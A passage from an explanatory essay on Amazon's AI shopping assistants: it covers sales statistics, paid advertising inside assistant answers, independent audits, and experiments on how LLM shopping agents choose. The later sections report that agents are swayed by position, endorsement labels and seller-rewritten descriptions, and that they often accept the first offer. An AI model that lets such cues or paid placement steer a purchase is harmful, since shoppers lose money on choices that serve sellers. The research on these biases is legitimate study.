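Shoppers who use the assistant buy at more than three times the rate of those who don't, but the store would make the same 140 sales without it. The gap in buying rates is a selection effect, because the two groups already differed before anyone asked the assistant a question.

A much smaller difference is enough to produce Amazon's figure for Rufus. If 22% of the ready shoppers used the assistant instead of 60%, then 26 of 124 users (21%) and 114 of 876 non-users (13%) would buy, making users 61% more likely to buy. A figure close to Amazon's 60% could therefore arise whether or not the assistant is useful.

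A randomized test could tell them apart. Amazon would show the assistant to 1,000 random visitors and hide it from another random 1,000. It would then compare the two whole groups, including people who were shown the assistant but ignored it. Each group would contain about 200 ready shoppers, so in the example each would make about 140 purchases.

If the group with the assistant made 154 purchases instead, the estimated effect would be 14 extra purchases, or seven per 100 users. With groups this small, a difference of 14 could easily be luck. Amazon could remove that doubt by including millions of customers.

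To find out whether shoppers gain, the test would also have to record what people paid for similar products, how long they took to choose, how many products they returned and whether they were still satisfied a month later. Amazon already holds much of this information. Large online stores routinely test changes this way, so Amazon has very likely run such tests on the assistant, but most of the comparisons it publishes are between users and non-users.

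### Black Friday 2026

*Black Friday Online Sales Hit New Record In United States* (ALT 104.7, 2026) reports that Americans spent a record $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, 11.1% more than the year before, and mentions shoppers using AI tools to find deals. The record is weak evidence that the tools helped, because inflation and the long-running move to online shopping would have raised the total without them.

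Manic (2026) found, in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (0.016%). This fits Jassy's remark in October that few people shopped through outside agents yet. The count probably excludes orders placed by Amazon's Auto Buy, because outsiders have no obvious way to identify them.

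Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon's Black Friday Week runs Nov 19-30* that Amazon would release deals at midnight and 8 a.m. Pacific time on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. With an Auto Buy request, a customer could get headphones at the midnight price while asleep.

Shoppers gain from a discount only if they still want the product. ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products* praised the price alerts and price history but warned that automatic orders could lead to duplicates and overspending. It advised people to set alerts only for things they already planned to buy. Amazon's sales figures don't distinguish unwanted discounted purchases from wanted ones unless customers return them.

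### Advertising in the assistant

For most shoppers, then, the value of AI depends on how good its advice is, and advertisers can pay to appear in that advice. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes how this works in Alexa for Shopping.

The assistant can include paid products among its suggestions. If a brand already advertises in Amazon's store, its existing campaigns are automatically eligible. When a shopper asks for a lamp for a child's bedroom, the assistant can show one whose maker has paid for the chance to appear. Amazon Ads calls that kind of request "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment".

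Advertisers can also have Amazon show sponsored prompts in search results and on product pages. Tapping one opens a conversation with the assistant about the product or brand. A prompt on a desk lamp's page might be "How does this lamp reduce eye strain?" A shopper could easily mistake it for one of the assistant's ordinary suggested questions.

Alexa+ has its own advertisements on Echo devices. In Amazon's example, a customer asks to see mirrorless cameras and a sponsored one appears in the results. The customer can then ask Alexa+ about it or add it to the cart.

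Amazon marks paid listings in ordinary search results with the word "Sponsored", but it does not explain in its post for advertisers how the assistant labels them in conversation. A label beside a product would be enough if the advertiser had paid only for its place in a list. With a sponsored prompt, the advertiser has paid to start the conversation, so the shopper also needs to know whether the answers that follow are part of the advertisement. Amazon Ads says the prompts act as "a virtual product expert", which makes it harder to tell advertising from the assistant's other answers. On a speaker without a screen, Alexa would have to say the label aloud.

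### The conflict of interest

Amazon earns money when shoppers buy and can also earn it from brands that want to influence what they choose. Its advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), almost a tenth of net sales. Smith cites a *Business Insider* report on internal documents that projected more than $700 million in operating profit from Rufus for 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027. The projections included advertisements inside Rufus's answers, so Amazon was planning for advertising income from Rufus when it was about a year old.

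The objection is strongest for advice on how much to spend, whether to replace something that still works, and where to buy, so shoppers have the most reason to be careful there. Amazon usually has a reason to prefer a $140 coffee machine to a $100 one, a purchase to no purchase, and its own store to a competitor's. If two machines cost $100 each and Amazon earns the same on both, it has little reason to favour either unless one brand advertises.

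Amazon replies that advertising helps shoppers discover products and brands that suit them. That is sometimes true. A good lamp from a new company has few reviews and may rank too low for anyone to find, but an advertisement can show it to people who would like it.

Amazon Ads reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a sponsored prompt continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of advertisement raises conversions by 6%. These results are good for advertisers, but they don't show whether shoppers who bought the advertised product would have been happier with the one they would otherwise have chosen.

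A better argument for trusting the assistant is that Amazon depends on repeat customers. A customer who regrets a purchase may return it, which costs Amazon money, and will be less willing to take the assistant's advice next time. Amazon also tells investors that Profitero, which analyses retail prices, has named it the lowest-priced American retailer for nine years in a row, with prices averaging 14% below those of other major American retailers. If so, the typical American shopper loses little money when the assistant recommends only products in Amazon's store.

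Although Amazon's prices were 14% lower on average, many products could still be cheaper elsewhere, as Le Recul found in France, and shoppers can't tell from the average which ones. The comparison behind the 14% figure did not cover Canada or Turkey.

Nobody outside Amazon seems to have directly tested whether advertising makes the assistant's recommendations worse. A researcher with access to the system could ask it the same questions with advertising switched on and off, then have people judge the recommendations without knowing which were which. Without such a test, the conflict of interest is a good reason to check the assistant's advice, but it does not show that the advice is bad.

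### Tests of Amazon's assistants

An independent test found that Alexa for Shopping answered similar requests inconsistently. The Center for Law and the Economy, a research group co-founded by Lina Khan, published the test on 30 July 2026. According to PPC Land, when the center's researchers asked for products such as boots or fly-fishing reels "made in the USA", the assistant replied that it had no access to that information. When they asked for products "in the USA", it listed American-made ones. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, was similarly inconsistent.

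Khan used to chair the Federal Trade Commission, which sued Amazon under her leadership, so the group is not a neutral observer. But the Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute separately reproduced the pattern in Alexa's answers, which makes the finding fairly solid. Amazon may have set up the software to handle the phrase "made in the USA" carefully, since it has a legal meaning in American advertising. Shoppers who use one wording miss products that another would find, and they won't know this if they accept the first answer.

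The researchers also found that both assistants could spot a listing whose details contradicted its made-in-USA label, but neither retailer used this ability to police its listings (Shopifreaks' *Alexa and Sparky can spot false made-in-USA labels, but don’t care* (2026)). Alexa generated the explanation that doing nothing stays easier for Amazon until Amazon itself suffers from the harm. This is poor evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of a company's motives without knowing anything about them.

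*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested whether Rufus worked equally well across English dialects. Using a new Amazon account, the researchers typed questions into the mobile app in several dialects and at decreasing levels of formality, then recorded whether each answer was unsure or incorrect. Rufus gave worse answers in minoritized dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. Amazon has since changed the assistant substantially, but the method would suit the Turkish beta because people rarely type complete, correct sentences into a shopping app.

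Orders placed through an Echo also depend on Alexa+, the general assistant. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue gave it 135 tasks and found that it got about half right. Pogue chose the tasks, and many had nothing to do with shopping, so the result doesn't measure how often Alexa+ gets orders wrong, but it is still a good reason to leave the spoken confirmation code on.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, a 2025 study, came closer to observing ordinary customers. Participants used Rufus to look for a monitor, a home chair, an outfit for a summer wedding or a jacket for a group hike. The purchases were hypothetical, so nobody spent their own money or used what they chose. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether software could stand in for customers in such tests, not whether the customers chose better.

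### What AI shopping agents choose

Controlled experiments on other systems give more precise results. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store and had the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop in it. Each model was shown eight products from real Amazon listings, arranged in two rows of four, and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. The products ranged from toothpaste to washing machines.

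For each type of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because the labels were random, differences in product quality could not explain their effect. Amazon's comparisons of users and non-users lack this kind of randomization.

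They then used the models' choices, nearly 4,000 for each model, to estimate how much each feature added to a product's score, *U*. The chance that a model picks product *j* is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, the odds become 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%. These are the results for a product that starts at 10%:

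| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled as an advertisement, but they preferred products in the top row, and advertisers mainly pay for a better position. If a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moved from the bottom row to the top and gained a "Sponsored" label, the two effects together would raise its chance to roughly 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, roughly 20% with GPT-4.1 and only about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

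With an "Overall Pick" endorsement, a seller could have raised a product's price by 92% and kept the same chance that Claude Sonnet 4 would select it. The older Alexa gave customers similar signals. According to *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), it typically answered a spoken request by describing one product, often explained the choice by calling it "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result", and added it to the cart by default.

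Price influenced the models' choices roughly as much as it influenced human shoppers' choices in earlier research. But when eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. Older models failed much more often, and larger discounts reduced the errors.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and weakened their preference for products labelled "Overall Pick". Shoppers who care about price should therefore probably say so, even when it seems obvious.

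Sellers can exploit these habits too. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but about a quarter produced large gains.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what shoppers gain. In its simulated market, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities. The researchers valued an order that met all these requirements at twice the dishes' average price, and any other order at zero. The customer's gain was the order's value minus its price.

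Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, from a restaurant with live music. A suitable order is worth $22 to them. If the agent finds one for $10, the customer gains $12, but if it spends the $10 at a restaurant without music, the customer loses the $10.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total gain. With ordinary keyword search, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with longer lists, most models contacted only a few businesses. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

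A later study, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, that biases can easily "hack" language models' recommendations. The problem evidently persisted beyond the models of 2025.

### How much carries over to Amazon

The tendency to choose the first reply probably matters least in Amazon's store, where sellers don't compete to reply first. Difficulty with long lists could matter more, because Amazon sells hundreds of millions of products and its software has to narrow them down before a model receives any. If the software leaves out the best coffee machine, the model can't recommend it.

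Position and endorsements are more likely to affect Amazon's assistant. Allouah and colleagues found the same kinds of bias when they replaced the web page with a plain ranked list, which is probably closer to what a store's own software gives a model. Amazon also decides the order of any such list, sells some of the places in its search results and awards its own endorsements. It could correct a bias, for example by shuffling products before the model compares them, or leave the bias alone and profit from it.

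The sizes of the effects don't carry over to Alexa for Shopping. The three models tended to choose from different columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose from the bottom row before an update and the top row after it. Much stronger models have appeared since, and Amazon has not named the ones its assistant uses. The experiment also used a shopper with no stated preferences, whereas Amazon's assistant may have access to the customer's past purchases and usual spending. That information should make a generic endorsement less important, though past purchases can also lead the assistant to keep recommending the same brands.

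Auto Buy largely avoids these biases because the shopper has already chosen the product, but a request such as "add healthy snacks to my cart" leaves the choice to the software. Shoppers can still reject what it picks, but if the assistant mentions four coffee machines out of several hundred, few people will look for others.
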